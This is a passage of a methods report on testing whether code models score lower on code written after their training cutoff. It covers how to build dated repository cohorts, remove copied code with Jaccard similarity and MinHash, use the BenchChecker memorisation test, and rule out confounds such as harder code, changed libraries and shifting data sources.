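Even with equal observation time, a star may be harder to earn now that many more projects compete for attention. Selecting the top 5% of each month's repositories by stars, rather than all those above a fixed number, adjusts for this. Deleted projects are hard to recover later, so it is best to download repositories every month as they reach the chosen age and keep the copies.

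A longer waiting period also shortens the span of new code available for testing. Under a 90-day rule, a dataset collected on 30 November 2026 can include only repositories created by 1 September. For a model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, that leaves just over two months of new projects. A 30-day rule would leave four months, but the projects would be less developed and their star counts less informative.

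### A recipe for dated cohorts

A tester who wants to measure a post-cutoff drop could combine the better parts of these designs as follows.

1. Choose an observation time, such as 90 days, and stop at the last month whose repositories have all reached that age.
2. For each month, list the public repositories created in the chosen language, leaving out forks.
3. Apply the same licence, size and popularity rules to every month, with all values measured at the chosen age.
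4. Draw the same number of repositories at random from each month.
5. Retrieve each repository as it stood at that age. Reject a supposedly new project if any of its commits predates the model's cutoff.
6. Extract functions by the same rules throughout, and draw one from each repository.
7. Remove copies of older code from the newer repositories.
8. Group the functions separately for each model. Pre-cutoff code must come from a version that existed before the cutoff, and post-cutoff code from a repository created after it. Aim for at least 768 functions in each group if the drop needs a margin of 5 points.

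Step 5 will miss imported code if someone has replaced its history with a single new commit, so step 7 is still necessary. Step 5 will also reject a few genuinely new projects whose programmers had the wrong date on their computers. This loses some data but does not harm the test unless those projects are unusual in other ways.

The published dataset should let other researchers find each function and check its date. Rahman and colleagues store the repository, file path, line numbers and commit identifier for every function. The commit identifier points to one exact version of the project, so the function can still be found after the file changes. Their tool also saves the search settings and the details of each repository in a separate file.

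For a temporal split, the dataset should also include:

- the repository's creation date, the function's commit and merge dates where known, and the date of download;
- the date that determined the cohort, and the rule for choosing it;
- the numbers of stars and commits at the chosen age and at download;
- the licence, and whether the repository is a fork;
- the random seed, a number that lets others repeat the same random draw;
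- the number of repositories left after each step, by month.

The counts can reveal a bias that is not visible in the final totals. Tamura and Tsugawa kept 96% of the 258,000 Java repositories they sampled, but only 37% of the 210,000 TypeScript repositories. Most of the TypeScript repositories they removed were dropped after download because they lacked named functions, parameters or variables in the file type searched. If one annual cohort lost that many projects and another did not, the remaining projects could differ in much more than their dates.

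## Finding old code inside new repositories

Commit dates don't identify all the old code in a new repository. When a programmer pastes in a file from another project, Git records the date of the new commit but nothing about the file's origin. The date parser in the travel planner, for example, would be dated 2025 instead of 2019. For this reason, Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, accepts splits by date as valid but warns that testers must still remove copies.

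### How common copying is

Most files on GitHub are copies of other files, as Lopes, Maj and colleagues found in *DéjàVu* (2017). They downloaded about 4.5 million projects in four languages, leaving out those that GitHub marks as forks. The projects held 428 million files, of which only 85 million were distinct, so about 80% were exact copies. (The paper's summary gives 70%, which does not fit its own counts.)

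| Language | Exact copies, all projects | Exact copies, 10,000 most-starred projects |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 40% | 9% |
| C and C++ | 73% | 41% |
| Python | 71% | 28% |
| JavaScript | 94% | 44% |

Máj (2023) argues from these figures in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* that choosing popular projects does not remove enough copies. A 50-star minimum, like the one in the annual Python cohorts, therefore only partly protects against copied code.

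Much of the copying comes from bundled libraries. JavaScript programmers install libraries into a folder called node_modules, and until 2015 the official advice was to store that folder in the repository. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included it, but those projects accounted for almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Copies also come from templates, such as the nearly identical files that Django, a Python framework, creates whenever someone starts a new website. Lopes and colleagues examined a small sample of near-duplicates (code that matches other code except for small edits) and found that most came from generators like this. They also found many school assignments, which students on the same course tend to build from the same starting code.

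Some new repositories are complete copies. If someone downloads a project and uploads it under a new name, GitHub does not mark it as a fork. In *A Dataset for GitHub Repository Deduplication*, Spinellis, Kotti and Mockus (2020) identified 10.6 million projects that copy others, either as forks or as unmarked copies. New repositories can also contain code from outside GitHub. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study that compared 1.9 million Python snippets from Stack Overflow with functions on GitHub and found strong evidence of copying.

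These rates make it unlikely that a large collection of new repositories contains only new code. But they do not measure how much of a new repository is old, because they count copies regardless of which came first.

Allamanis examined ten datasets whose makers had already tried to remove exact copies and found that 5% to 69% of the remaining items were near-duplicates. To measure how copies affect scores, he trained a small model to predict the next token of JavaScript code. It was right 55.1% of the time when the test included copies of training files and 49.1% when it did not. On names, such as variable names, accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6% without the copies. Larger versions of the model gained more from the copies. Old code in a post-cutoff test set would inflate a model's score in the same way.

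### Finding near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file and looks for matches. But one extra space changes the hash, so testers also need a measure of partial similarity. The usual choice is Jaccard similarity. The tester splits each piece of code into tokens, collects the distinct tokens into sets A and B, and divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either:

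J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the calendar library's date parser looks like this:

```python
def parse_date(text):
    day, month, year = text.split("/")
    return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
```

The author of the travel planner copies it and renames `text` to `value`. If the tester counts only names and literal values, each version has nine distinct tokens. The two versions share eight of the ten distinct tokens between them, so the similarity is 8/10 = 0.80. With a threshold of 0.85, a common choice, the tester would miss the copy. If the tester also counts keywords and punctuation, each version has 17 distinct tokens and the similarity is 16/18, or 0.89, so the tester would catch it.

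Renaming one of n distinct tokens gives a similarity of (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 0.85 only when n is at least 13. Short functions therefore need a lower threshold or a broader definition of a token. A lower threshold can mistake new code for old, because two programmers may independently write almost the same five-line function.

Allamanis compared files using only the names and literals in their code. He required a similarity of at least 0.8 between the sets of tokens and at least 0.7 when repeated tokens were included, and skipped files with fewer than 20 name tokens. He checked 200 of the resulting pairs by hand, and all were real duplicates. This shows that the method rarely flags whole files that aren't duplicates, but not how many copies it misses. Many functions would also fall below the 20-token minimum.

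Computing every similarity exactly is slow, so tools estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token, and the tool keeps only the smallest number for each piece of code. Two pieces have the same smallest number if the token with the smallest number across both pieces appears in both, and the chance of that equals their Jaccard similarity, J. With 256 hash functions, each piece gets a list of 256 numbers, and the share of positions where two lists agree estimates J. At J = 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/256), or 0.025.

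Comparing 384 new functions with 10 million old ones would still take 3.84 billion comparisons. Tools avoid most of them by splitting each list into groups, say 32 groups of eight numbers, and comparing two pieces of code only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance that a pair with similarity J is compared is 1 − (1 − J⁸)³², which is over 99.9% at J = 0.85, about 12% at J = 0.5 and roughly one in a billion at J = 0.05.

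### Why a low average proves little

Cao and colleagues used MinHash to compare their annual cohorts. The average Jaccard similarity between cohorts was 0.05 to 0.06, far below 0.85, so they concluded that the overlap was minimal. They also assumed that repositories created after The Stack's collection period could not overlap with it.

The average similarity cannot support this conclusion, because two cohorts of 384 functions form 147,456 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. Suppose unrelated pairs have an average similarity of 0.055, and every function in the newer cohort is an exact copy of a different function in the older one. The 384 copied pairs, each with a similarity of 1, would raise the overall average only to 0.0575, which is still within the range that Cao and colleagues report.

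A better measure is each new function's highest similarity to any older function. The tester can then count the new functions whose score exceeds the threshold. The search must cover all the older code available, not just the sample. If the original of a copied function is one of two million functions from its year, a sample of 384 has about a one in 5,000 chance of including it.

### BenchChecker: testing whether a model knows a repository

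The training data of commercial models is usually secret, so it cannot be searched for copies. BenchChecker, a tool by Wu and colleagues, tests the model instead. It works in two stages and needs only the model's text output, its cutoff date and the public history of the code.

In the first stage, the tool gives the model the beginning of a snippet from the repository and checks whether it can produce the next word, called the target. A useful snippet meets three conditions:

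- It recurs within the repository, because models memorise repeated text more readily. The tool looks for repeated blocks of code, repeated text such as licence notices, and words that often appear together.
- Few other repositories contain the target. The tool checks this against a large reference collection of public code.
- The preceding text gives little clue to the target. A small language model, which should have memorised less, estimates how hard the target is to guess.

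All three conditions matter. In a test with StarCoder on the repositories of SWE-bench Verified, the first stage separated seen from unseen repositories perfectly (AUC 1.00). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.66 without the first condition, 0.65 without the second, and 0.85 without the third.

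The tool collects many answers to each query and records a hit if any of them contains the exact target. Even a model that has never seen the repository will get some hits, at a rate P₀. The p-value is the probability that such a model would get at least k hits in n queries:

p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Wu and colleagues found that the best values of P₀ were about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. If the tool makes 20 queries about a Python repository, a model unfamiliar with the repository should get 1.6 hits on average. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the tool flags the repository if the model gets five hits (p = 0.018) but not if it gets four (p = 0.071). For a Java repository, five hits in 20 give p = 0.37, and it takes eight to fall below 0.05. The real calculation also gives more weight to rare and unpredictable targets. It treats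 the queries as independent, but snippets from one repository are only approximately so, and the tool removes similar queries to reduce the problem.

The second stage applies to bug-fixing tests and checks whether the fix is still in the repository as it stood at the model's cutoff. The tool first looks for matching code. If the match is unclear, it inserts the repository's version and runs the tests. This stage never queries the model, so it gives the same result for all models with the same cutoff. The result can be wrong if the cutoff is wrong.

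### How accurate it is

Wu and colleagues tested the tool on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2 with six collections of bug fixes. The two stages together had an AUC of around 0.9 and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of unseen fixes. Four older methods, which rely on the probabilities the model assigns to words, had AUCs near 0.5.

The paper treats all three models as having trained on The Stack v2, with a cutoff of September 2023. This cannot be right for StarCoder, which came out in May 2023, or for CodeGen2, whose paper appeared the same month. Some repositories that Wu and colleagues labelled as seen may therefore be missing from those models' training data. The "unseen" label is more reliable, because the researchers added 100 Python and 100 Java repositories that all appeared after September 2023.

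The first stage had a higher error rate on these newer repositories than in the combined figures. With StarCoder2, it flagged 29% to 30% of the unseen repositories in two of the six collections. Wu and colleagues traced 90.3% of the first stage's false alarms to reused code. For example, one flagged project contained a standard template for business applications, including the rare name `AuthorizationScope`. Such a flag is useful for a temporal split because the repository does contain old code.

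The researchers then applied both stages to 159 leaderboard entries on SWE-bench Verified and the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test. They compared each entry's score on all tasks with its score on the tasks the tool classified as clean. The best entry on SWE-bench Verified, which used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed, solved 394 of 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 clean ones (74.7%). GPT-4's score fell further, from 22.4% to 12.9%. Among the top ten entries, the largest relative fall was 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench.

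Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models depend less on memorisation. This is plausible, but the clean tasks are not a random sample. Many are clean only because developers later rewrote or removed the fix, and a model could have seen it in an older copy of the project. About 3% of the Python fixes and 10% of the Java fixes had disappeared from their repositories by the cutoff but were still in The Stack v2. The results for hard tasks also rest on small numbers. Doubao-Seed solved 19 of the 42 tasks expected to take a programmer one to four hours. Only 25 of the 42 were clean for that model, and it solved nine of those.

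### Old code in RepoBench

The most relevant result for temporal splits comes from a newer version of RepoBench, which contains repositories created between 6 October and 31 December 2023. Wu and colleagues ran the first stage on 580 of these repositories with three models. The last column uses each model's release date as the latest possible cutoff.

| Model | Flagged, p < 0.05 | Share of 580 | No hits, p = 1.0 | Latest possible cutoff |
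|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 78 | 13.4% | 292 | August 2023 |
| DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite | 82 | 14.1% | 278 | June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 11.7% | 290 | May 2024 |

CodeLlama is the only one of the three models released early enough that it could not have trained on the new repositories. Cao and colleagues traced the upload of a smaller CodeLlama model to 24 August 2023, and that of another company's model built on the 34B version to 29 August. The other two models came out months after the last repository appeared. Wu and colleagues describe the overlap with the models' reported cutoffs as "minimal" but give no dates. CodeLlama has about as many flags as the other two models, so late training data is not needed to explain the flags.

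With a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about 29 flags among 580 unfamiliar repositories, and rarely more than 40. If that estimate is right, more than half of each model's flags have another cause. But the estimate depends heavily on P₀. If every repository had 20 queries and the tool used the Python rate of 0.08, it would flag a repository at five hits. A model whose real guessing rate was also 0.08 would reach five hits on an unfamiliar repository 1.8% of the time, so chance would produce only 11 flags. If the real rate were 0.12, chance would produce 48 flags, and at 0.15 it would produce 99, more than the tool flagged for any model. Wu and colleagues adjusted P₀ for each model in the leaderboard study but describe no such adjustment for RepoBench.

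About half the repositories had no hits, which suggests that the models were not simply good at guessing everywhere. The flagged repositories seem to differ from the rest, and in at least one case the reason is clear. The tool flagged a collection of Java teaching projects for all three models, and GitHub has hosted a very similar project under the same name since 2018. Searching for older copies of all the flagged repositories would show how typical this is.

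The models also completed up to 60% more lines exactly in flagged repositories than in the others. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training on the same code. Some of the difference may instead come from how the tool selects repositories. It flags those in which the model predicts words well, and conventional code would make both words and lines easier to predict.

### What a tester can remove

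If the data from every stage of training is open, the tester can search it for each function in the post-cutoff set and remove exact copies and near-duplicates. The tester can repeat the test with several similarity thresholds to see whether the drop in performance changes. The search will miss some familiar code, such as functions that someone has thoroughly rewritten or translated from another language.

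If the training data is closed, the tester can instead search public code from before the cutoff, such as *The Stack v2* or Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) used Software Heritage to study how to trace code to its origin. A match shows that the code is old, but not that the model trained on it. Code without a match may still have come from a deleted repository, a private project or a tutorial. BenchChecker can add evidence about whether the model trained on the code, but it flags whole repositories rather than individual functions, and an unflagged repository may still contain a few copied functions.

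The tester must clean the older code by the same rule as the newer code, or the cleaning itself can create a drop in score. Suppose 20% of each cohort is template code, and the model correctly completes 90% of the template code and 50% of the rest. Both cohorts score 58%. Removing the templates only from the newer cohort lowers its score to 50%, an eight-point drop unrelated to the cutoff. To avoid this, the tester can keep a function in either cohort only if it has no close match in code from before that cohort's year.

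## Checking whether newer code is simply harder or different

Even with the right cutoff and no old code in the newer set, a model may score lower on newer code because the code has changed. This is clearest in tools without training data, such as CodeQL, a static analyser that uses human-written rules to search source code for security holes without running it. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested three CodeQL releases on code from 2016 to 2025. The 2024 release could not have memorised the older code, yet its F1 was lower on later code, by 0.033 on average at a gap of one year and by 0.162 at nine years.

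The test used 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after one. A tool flags a snapshot if it reports at least one problem in the relevant changed files. The formula for F1 uses precision (P), the share of flagged snapshots that are vulnerable, and recall (R), the share of vulnerable snapshots that the tool flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The 2024 release flagged 2,529 snapshots, of which 1,265 were vulnerable, so its precision was 0.50. There were 9,650 vulnerable snapshots in all, so its recall was 0.13 and its F1 was 0.21.

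Each year's snapshots came from a different mix of projects, so for each pair of years, Tang and colleagues compared only the projects with both vulnerable and fixed snapshots in both years. Suppose a project has five vulnerable and four fixed snapshots from 2018, and three vulnerable and six fixed from 2020. The smallest of these counts is three, so they would draw three of each kind from each year. They repeated the draw 100 times, averaged the results, and then averaged over all pairs of years with the same gap.

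| Gap | Pairs of years | CodeQL 2021 | CodeQL 2024 | CodeQL 2026 | Infer 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | −0.012 | −0.033 | −0.017 | +0.005 |
| 3 years | 7 | −0.027 | −0.073 | −0.051 | +0.039 |
| 5 years | 5 | −0.031 | −0.138 | −0.095 | +0.067 |
| 7 years | 3 | −0.020 | −0.084 | −0.053 | +0.110 |
| 9 years | 1 | +0.051 | −0.162 | +0.056 | +0.137 |

The nine-year figures come from 12 projects and about 60 snapshots from each year, so they are much less certain than the others. Two of the three releases of Infer, another static analyser, scored higher on later code at every gap. The same change in the code can therefore lower one tool's score and raise another's.

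The evidence suggests that outdated rules are not the main cause of CodeQL's losses. If they were, the oldest release should lose the most, and a release newer than all the code should lose little. But the 2021 release lost less than the 2024 release, and the 2026 release still lost 0.095 at five years. These results are not decisive, because a new release can contain old rules, and the 2021 release's overall F1 was only 0.12, which left it little room to fall. The releases also differ in how they process a project before applying the rules. Rules do explain some individual failures, such as a missing check in the monitoring program Nagios that no release's rules covered.

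The fall in F1 probably means that the tool raised fewer alarms on later code, so it also doesn't show that the newer security holes were harder to find. The 2024 release flagged 13.1% of the vulnerable snapshots and 13.0% of the fixed ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. With precision at 0.5, F1 depends only on how often the tool raises an alarm. It is 0.09 if the tool flags 5% of snapshots, 0.21 if it flags 13%, and 0.67 if it flags everything.

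### Libraries that change

Code models face a related problem when the libraries that programs use change. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They catalogued each version's public interfaces (the functions and other components programmers can call, and their parameters) by comparing the official documentation with an installed copy of the library. They called an interface stable if it was identical in every version covered, and evolving if any version had added, removed or altered it. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name functions from descriptions, and recall parameters.

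Scores on stable interfaces barely changed from the oldest version to the newest, but scores on evolving interfaces fell. On PyTorch, the gap between the two widened from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling the models which version to use hardly helped.

Memorisation of test code is unlikely to be the cause. The calls to stable interfaces came from projects that used the same library versions, so models that had memorised the older projects should have done better on those calls too.

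Cipollone and colleagues also checked whether the decline came from versions being close to a model's cutoff. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the test, but their scores on evolving interfaces still declined. For models with cutoffs inside the period covered, the scores fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and another 8.3 after it. The researchers conclude that the scores depend on how much code using each version existed when the model was trained.

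The three models with late cutoffs are good evidence that scores can fall well before the cutoff. The flat scores on stable interfaces are weaker evidence, because a model does not need recent data to know an interface that never changed. The 8.3-point fall suggests that the cutoff also matters, since a model cannot have learned an interface that came out after its training. In a temporal split, newer code tends to use newer library versions, so a model can lose points because it does not know the new interfaces, even if it never memorised any of the older test code.

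### Harder problems or lost familiarity

Contest problems rarely need outside libraries, but their difficulty can vary from month to month. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tests models on LiveCodeBench's dated problems in 12 programming languages. Averaged over the languages, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a pass@1 of 74.7% on all 1,055 problems but 64.0% on those from February to May 2025. The ten best models' monthly scores dropped in steps around the models' cutoffs and stayed lower afterwards.

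LiveCodeBench attributes models' higher scores on older problems to their having seen those problems in training. But the later problems may have been harder, or the mix of problems from the three contest sites may have changed. The monthly averages combine problems of all difficulties, so they cannot rule out either possibility.

The timing of the drops could help distinguish the two explanations. Exposure should make each model's score drop at its own cutoff, whereas harder problems should lower every model's score in the same month. But the leading models' cutoffs are too close together for this test. Five of the ten best results on the newest problems come from Qwen3 models with the same estimated cutoff, 31 October 2024, and the estimated cutoff for DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a month later.

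### A changing mix of sources

A dataset assembled from several sources can show a trend over time only because the sources cover different periods. Loose and colleagues combined 20 published datasets of code changes, some of which fix security holes. Their main collection has 88,687 changes from 1,341 projects, but 35 of those projects supply three quarters of the changes. The original datasets covered different projects in different periods, so the date of a change partly indicates which dataset it came from.

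The shrinking share of security fixes would lower F1 even if the model worked as well as before. Suppose a model always catches 60% of security fixes and wrongly flags 20% of other changes. If 32% of the changes are security fixes, its precision and F1 are both 0.59. If the share halves to 16%, precision falls to 0.36 and F1 to 0.45.

Differences in label quality between periods could have a similar effect. Loose and colleagues had security experts check 200 of the changes. Among changes labelled as security fixes, the label was right for 91% of those with an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but for only 29% of those without one. A good model would therefore look worse on a period in which more of the labelled fixes had no entry.

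Loose and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. Its F1 was 0.47 when they split the data by project and 0.30 when they split it by date. The classifier had no pretraining that could have exposed it to the test data, so memorisation cannot explain the difference. The changing mix of projects is a plausible cause, but they did not repeat the analysis with a fixed mix, so it is unclear how much of the difference it explains.

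### Comparing the two sets of code

Before attributing a drop to memorisation, a tester should compare the older and newer code on:

- length, in lines and in tokens;
- complexity;
- subject, such as web development or numerical computing;
- the libraries used and their versions;
- popularity, measured at the same age.

The comparison should cover the distribution of values as well as the average. If every function in one set has 16 lines, while half the functions in another have 4 lines and half have 28, both sets average 16 lines, but the second may be much harder for a model.

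The usual measure of complexity is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code. To calculate it, a tool draws the function as a chart with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move between steps. With E arrows and N nodes, the complexity of a single function is E − N + 2. For most functions, this equals the number of decisions plus one. The following function has two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3:

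```python
def ticket_price(age, member):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    if member and age >= 65:
        return 6
    return 10
```

Some tools count the `and` as another decision and report 4, so the tester must use the same tool for both sets. The measure also misses much of what makes code difficult. A function with ten simple checks has a complexity of 11, while a dense mathematical formula on one line has a complexity of 1.

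The tester can separately score functions that use only stable library interfaces. If scores on newer code drop just as much for these functions, changes to library interfaces cannot be the reason.

### Matching and weighting

If the two sets differ, the tester can match them, as Tang and colleagues did with projects. The tester pairs each older function with a newer one of similar length, complexity and subject, and drops any function that has no match. This makes the comparison fairer but reduces the sample, and the result applies only to the kinds of code that appear in both sets.

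Weighting keeps all the functions but makes some count for more. Suppose a model completes 70% of short functions and 40% of long ones, whatever their age. Half of the older functions are short, but only 20% of the newer ones are.

| | Short functions | Long functions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older code | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Newer code | 20% | 80% | 46% |
| Newer code, weighted | 50% | 50% | 55% |

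The nine-point drop disappears when the tester gives each short newer function a weight of 2.5 and each long one a weight of 0.625. These weights also increase the margin of error, because they make a sample of 384 newer functions only as informative as an unweighted sample of about 246. Weighting fails if one set has no functions of a given kind, because it has none to weight.

Both methods correct only for differences that the tester has measured. Even after matching their projects, Tang and colleagues could not ensure that the code from the two years had the same types of security holes or came from the same parts of each project.

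### Following the same projects

Another check is to follow individual projects over several years, because a combined score can change when projects enter or leave the sample. The combined F1 of Semgrep, the third analyser that Tang and colleagues tested, rose from 0.42 on code from 2021 to 0.53 on code from 2024, but the number of projects in the sample fell from 92 to 45. Among the 61 projects with data from at least five years, Semgrep's F1 tended to rise in 27 and fall in 25.

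Trends for single projects can be very noisy. The largest falls in Semgrep's F1, from 1 to 0, all began in years with only two snapshots of the project, so one changed answer was enough to cause them. A flat trend can also be misleading. Infer 1.1 showed no trend in 178 of 202 projects, but its F1 was zero every year in 176 of those.

Following the same projects over time is better for studying how code changes than for supplying the unseen test code in a temporal split, because new code in an old project may resemble code the model was trained on.

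### Using a control that cannot have memorised the code

The most direct check is to give the same test to a control model whose training ended before either the older or the newer code existed. If the control also scores lower on the newer code, memorisation cannot explain its drop. The tester can then subtract the control's drop from the drop of the model being tested.

Suppose the older code is from 2024 and the newer code is from 2026. A model with a cutoff of June 2025 scores 60% on the older code and 45% on the newer code, while a control with a cutoff of December 2022 scores 40% and 34%. The first model drops 15 points and the control drops 6, so the change in the code does not explain the other 9 points. This assumes that the change lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong if one model is much weaker. The 9 points may also come partly from legitimate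 knowledge, because the first model could have learned about the libraries of 2024 without memorising any of the test functions.

The results from Ivanova and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. By their estimates, the training data of the Qwen2.5-Coder models ended in March 2024, so it should contain none of the problems in the table. The training data of the Qwen3 models may include those published before November 2024.

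| Model | Estimated cutoff | Problems from July 2024 to May 2025 | Problems from February to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | March 2024 | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | March 2024 | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | October 2024 | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | October 2024 | 51.3% | 48.6% |

The older models did equally well in both periods, while the newer ones did about three points worse on the latest problems. That favours exposure over difficulty as the explanation, but only slightly. Qwen3-30B-Instruct-2507 did no worse on them. The older models also solve far fewer problems, probably the easier ones, so they would lose little if only the hardest problems became harder.

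A rule-based tool can also serve as a control if it performs the same task as the model. One such tool is not enough, because CodeQL and Infer show opposite trends.

### Showing that two sets are similar enough

A non-significant result on a test for differences does not show that the sets are equal, though testers often treat it that way. It means only that the data could plausibly have come from sets with no difference. With a small sample, the same data may also be consistent with a large difference.

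An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a difference large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

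Suppose the newer functions have an average cyclomatic complexity 0.6 higher than the older ones, both sets have a standard deviation of 5, and the tester has chosen a margin of 1.

| Functions in each set | Significance test | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not significant (p = 0.40) | −0.56 to 1.76 | Not shown |
| 384 | Not significant (p = 0.10) | 0.01 to 1.19 | Not shown |
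| 1,500 | Significant (p = 0.001) | 0.30 to 0.90 | Yes |

With 100 or 384 functions, the measured difference is not statistically significant, but the real difference could still exceed the margin. With 1,500, the difference is significant but clearly smaller than the margin. A tester who relied on the significance test would accept the two uncertain comparisons and reject the one that shows the sets are similar enough.

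The margin should depend on how much the difference could affect the score. If a model loses about two points for each extra unit of complexity, a margin of one unit allows a drop of about two points from complexity alone. That is acceptable when the observed drop is 15 points but not when it is three. Small differences in length, complexity and libraries can also add up, even if each is within its own margin.

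An equivalence test on the control's scores is therefore useful too, since those scores reflect all of these differences together. If the control scores around 50% and the two sets are equally hard, the test needs about 1,700 functions in each set to have an 80% chance of showing that the control's drop is within five points of zero. With 384 functions in each set, the 90% interval extends almost six points either side of the observed drop, so the test could not show this even if the control scored the same on both sets.

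## Choosing the task and the score

Even when the older and newer code are equally hard, how much a model's score drops on code written after its training cutoff depends on the task. Having memorised a function helps a model a lot if it must reproduce the text, and less if any working program will do.

| Task | What counts as correct | How recall of the original helps |
|---|---|---|
| Give a problem's title | The original title | It is almost the only way to succeed |
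| Restore a function's last line | The original line, exactly | It settles the wording if several lines would work |
| Answer a question about a repository | Agreement with a published answer | It can supply the whole answer |
| Write a class from its outline | Passing tests | It supplies details missing from the outline |
| Repair a bug | Passing tests | It points to the faulty code and one possible fix |

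Roberts and colleagues used the first task to check directly for memorisation, and they also asked models to solve the same contest problems. The other tasks test both recall and skill, to varying degrees.

### What each task rewards

Cao and colleagues hid the last statement of each function and asked the model to restore it. An answer had to match the original exactly, except that any print statement could replace another. They chose this task because every model they tested could do it and it needs no written description that might give the model extra clues.

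Suppose the hidden line is `return width * height`. A model that writes `return height * width` fails, although the result is the same. A model that has memorised the function will get the order right. But many last lines, such as `return result`, are easy to guess from the code above them, so a model can often succeed without having memorised the function.

Cao and colleagues also rewrote the functions in Code-2021 to see whether a change of form would disrupt recall. Replacing variable names with synonyms changed the models' scores by between −1.4 and +3.7 points. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops, and the reverse, raised every model's score, by as much as 11.4 points for GitHub Copilot. This increase is probably an artefact. One of the scores, 41.8%, is impossible with 384 functions, but all eight are possible with 122. It seems that the rewritten set contained only functions with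 loops, while the original set contained every kind.

Unlike exact matching, tests accept any code that behaves correctly. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) used them to score models on writing whole Python classes (bundles of related functions and data). Each model received the names, parameters and documentation, and a tool generated tests from the original class. Half of the 400 classes came from CodeSearchNet, an older collection often used for training, and half came from repositories created after 31 March 2025. Seven models passed between 25% and 34% of the tests on average. Only one model's results differed significantly between old and new classes, and the difference was negligible in size.

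This is weak evidence against contamination. CodeSearchNet contains separate functions rather than whole classes, and Rahman and colleagues could not confirm that the models had trained on it. The tests also covered only 59% of the branches in the real classes, so some wrong programs may have passed.

The newer classes were also longer, averaging 188 lines against 74. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in length (p = 0.26) and treated the sets as comparable, though they acknowledged that this doesn't prove the sets are equivalent. With 200 classes in each set, the averages differ by about five standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But longer classes should be harder, so the extra length would tend to cause a drop in scores on the newer set rather than hide one.

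Bug repair also relies on tests, and several different changes may fix the same bug. Recall matters less here than in restoring a line, because the model can read the project and run its code to find the fault.

Recall can help models much more on questions about a repository. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,318 questions about 134 Java projects from Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site, and tested two models on 482 of them. Language models rated each response from 1 to 10 against the answer the questioner had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97.

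Some responses repeated the accepted answers almost word for word, which supports recall as one cause of the gap. Later questions may also have been harder. When Alebachew and colleagues let Claude search the projects' code, its scores rose to 7.00 on the older questions and 5.68 on the newer ones, so access to the code did not close the gap. They dated GPT-4o's cutoff to 1 June 2024, although the model was released in May. This error would tend to make the gap look smaller.

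### Two kinds of question from the same papers

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of question format directly in *Test of Time*. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from 1,098 of the papers into 1,643 questions, each with a single answer that required several steps of reasoning. Eight models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025 answered them.

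Across the eight models and two subjects, scores were on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78.

The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from 400 of the papers by removing five important terms from each abstract. Three of the eight models answered these questions, and all three scored lower on papers published after their cutoffs. The table shows the change in score after the cutoff, in percentage points.

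| Model | Fill-in-the-blank | Model-written, mathematics | Model-written, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −0.7 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 | +4.1 | +2.5 |

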